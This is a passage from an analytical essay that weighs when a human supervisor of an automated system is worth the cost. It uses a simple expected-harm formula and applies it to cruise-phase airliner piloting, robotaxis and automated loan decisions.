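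The table also treats all mistakes as equal, and the two sides disagree mainly about this. If the reviewer's wrong changes only cause delays while the machine's rare mistakes kill people, the reviewer may be worth having even in the last row, provided they catch those deadly mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues have the better evidence on routine monitoring. Defenders of the human role have a stronger case where people are actively involved and know something the machine does not, as the captains did when they returned to the A350 cockpit.

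Accountability alone doesn't require a human supervisor, since a company can be legally responsible for a machine's decision without one. A supervisor who has no real chance of stopping an accident mostly gives the company someone to blame.

### What decides a case

The arguments so far can be combined into one comparison. When a system meets a situation it cannot handle, either a human steps in or an automatic fallback has to cope. Adding the human is worthwhile if

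q × d × (b − h) × L > K

- q is how often such situations occur.
- d is the chance that the human finds out in time to act.
- b is the chance that the automatic fallback fails.
- h is the chance that the human fails after stepping in.
- L is the harm done by a failure.
- K is the cost of having the human, including any harm from their own mistakes.

**Time and detectability** both affect d. If the hazard arrives in one second, or nobody can tell that something is wrong, d is close to zero and even a highly skilled human is no help. **A safe fallback state** lowers b, so a machine that can stop needs a human less than one that has to keep flying. **Reversibility** affects L, because a mistake that people can correct later does less harm. **Human performance in novel situations** determines h. If people do no better than the fallback, b − h is zero or negative, and adding them cannot help.

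Suppose a system meets one such situation every 100,000 hours, and the human finds out in time in half of these cases. If the fallback fails 10% of the time and the human 2%, the human prevents one failure every 2.5 million hours. If engineers then improve the fallback so that it fails only 3% of the time, the same human prevents one every 20 million hours, because there are fewer failures left to prevent.

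None of these numbers is easy to measure, least of all q, but the formula still helps identify which fact would change a decision.

### An airliner in cruise

Pilots in cruise usually have more time to respond to a problem than drivers do. A sick passenger or a fuel leak allows minutes or hours, though a loss of pressure allows only seconds. Modern aircraft report most faults, but not all. For example, Zon and Roelen note that false satellite signals can shift the displayed position without setting off an alarm. Noticing the shift depends on an alert pilot, and the simulator results suggest that a pilot may not be alert after two hours alone.

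The fallback is weak because the aircraft has to land and no airliner has an emergency landing system as complete as Autoland. A failure could kill hundreds of people. This is one of the main reasons European rules require two pilots on large aircraft but only one on some small aircraft.

So a human must remain, and the dispute is about the second pilot. A sleeping pilot can't help detect problems and needs time after waking to become useful. Current evidence favours keeping both pilots awake except for short naps. That could change if a monitor proved as good as a colleague at noticing that a pilot is impaired, the aircraft could fly itself safely for at least 35 minutes after most failures, and software could check the decisions of a pilot flying alone. It would also take larger trials that include sudden failures and pilots who are actually asleep.

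### A robotaxi

When a child runs into the road, remote staff would respond too late and a safety driver might not be watching, so the car has to handle the hazard itself. Waymo's crash record suggests that it usually does so better than a human driver.

Once the car has stopped, a human can be useful again, for example by judging from the camera images whether a police officer is waving the car through. Stopping is also a much better fallback than anything an aircraft has, even though stopped cars caused trouble in San Francisco.

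The case for keeping a human in the driver's seat is weak where a system has a good record over enough miles. It is still strong for a new system, or for an established one in a new city or on icy roads, where its record may not apply. Either way, the company must keep people available in case the whole fleet fails at once.

### A loan decision

A bank has hours or days to decide on a loan, so a person has time to review the decision. Waiting is also an easy fallback. The bank can reverse a wrong refusal, although by then the applicant may have lost a house or paid more elsewhere.

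Detecting mistakes is harder. A bank may wait years to find out that a borrower cannot repay. If it turns someone down, it never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so wrongful refusals may never be discovered. Unfair patterns, such as those in Amazon's recruiting tool, show up only when someone compares many decisions.

Reviewing everything is also expensive. Suppose that a review costs $50, a wrongful refusal does $2,000 of harm, and a reviewer corrects half of them. The review pays for itself if the refusal has more than a 5% chance of being wrong:

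5% × 50% × $2,000 = $50

If 1% of all refusals are wrong, reviewing every refusal costs five times as much as the harm it prevents. If 20% of the refusals that applicants contest are wrong, reviewing only the contested ones prevents $200 of harm for each $50 spent. Applicants who contest a refusal may also supply facts the model lacks, such as proof that a debt on their record belongs to somebody else.

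The bank does not need a person to approve every loan, but it does need people to handle appeals, with the power to overturn a decision and time to read the file. It needs others to test the model regularly for errors and unfair patterns, and to occasionally approve a few small loans that the model would have refused, to see whether those borrowers repay.
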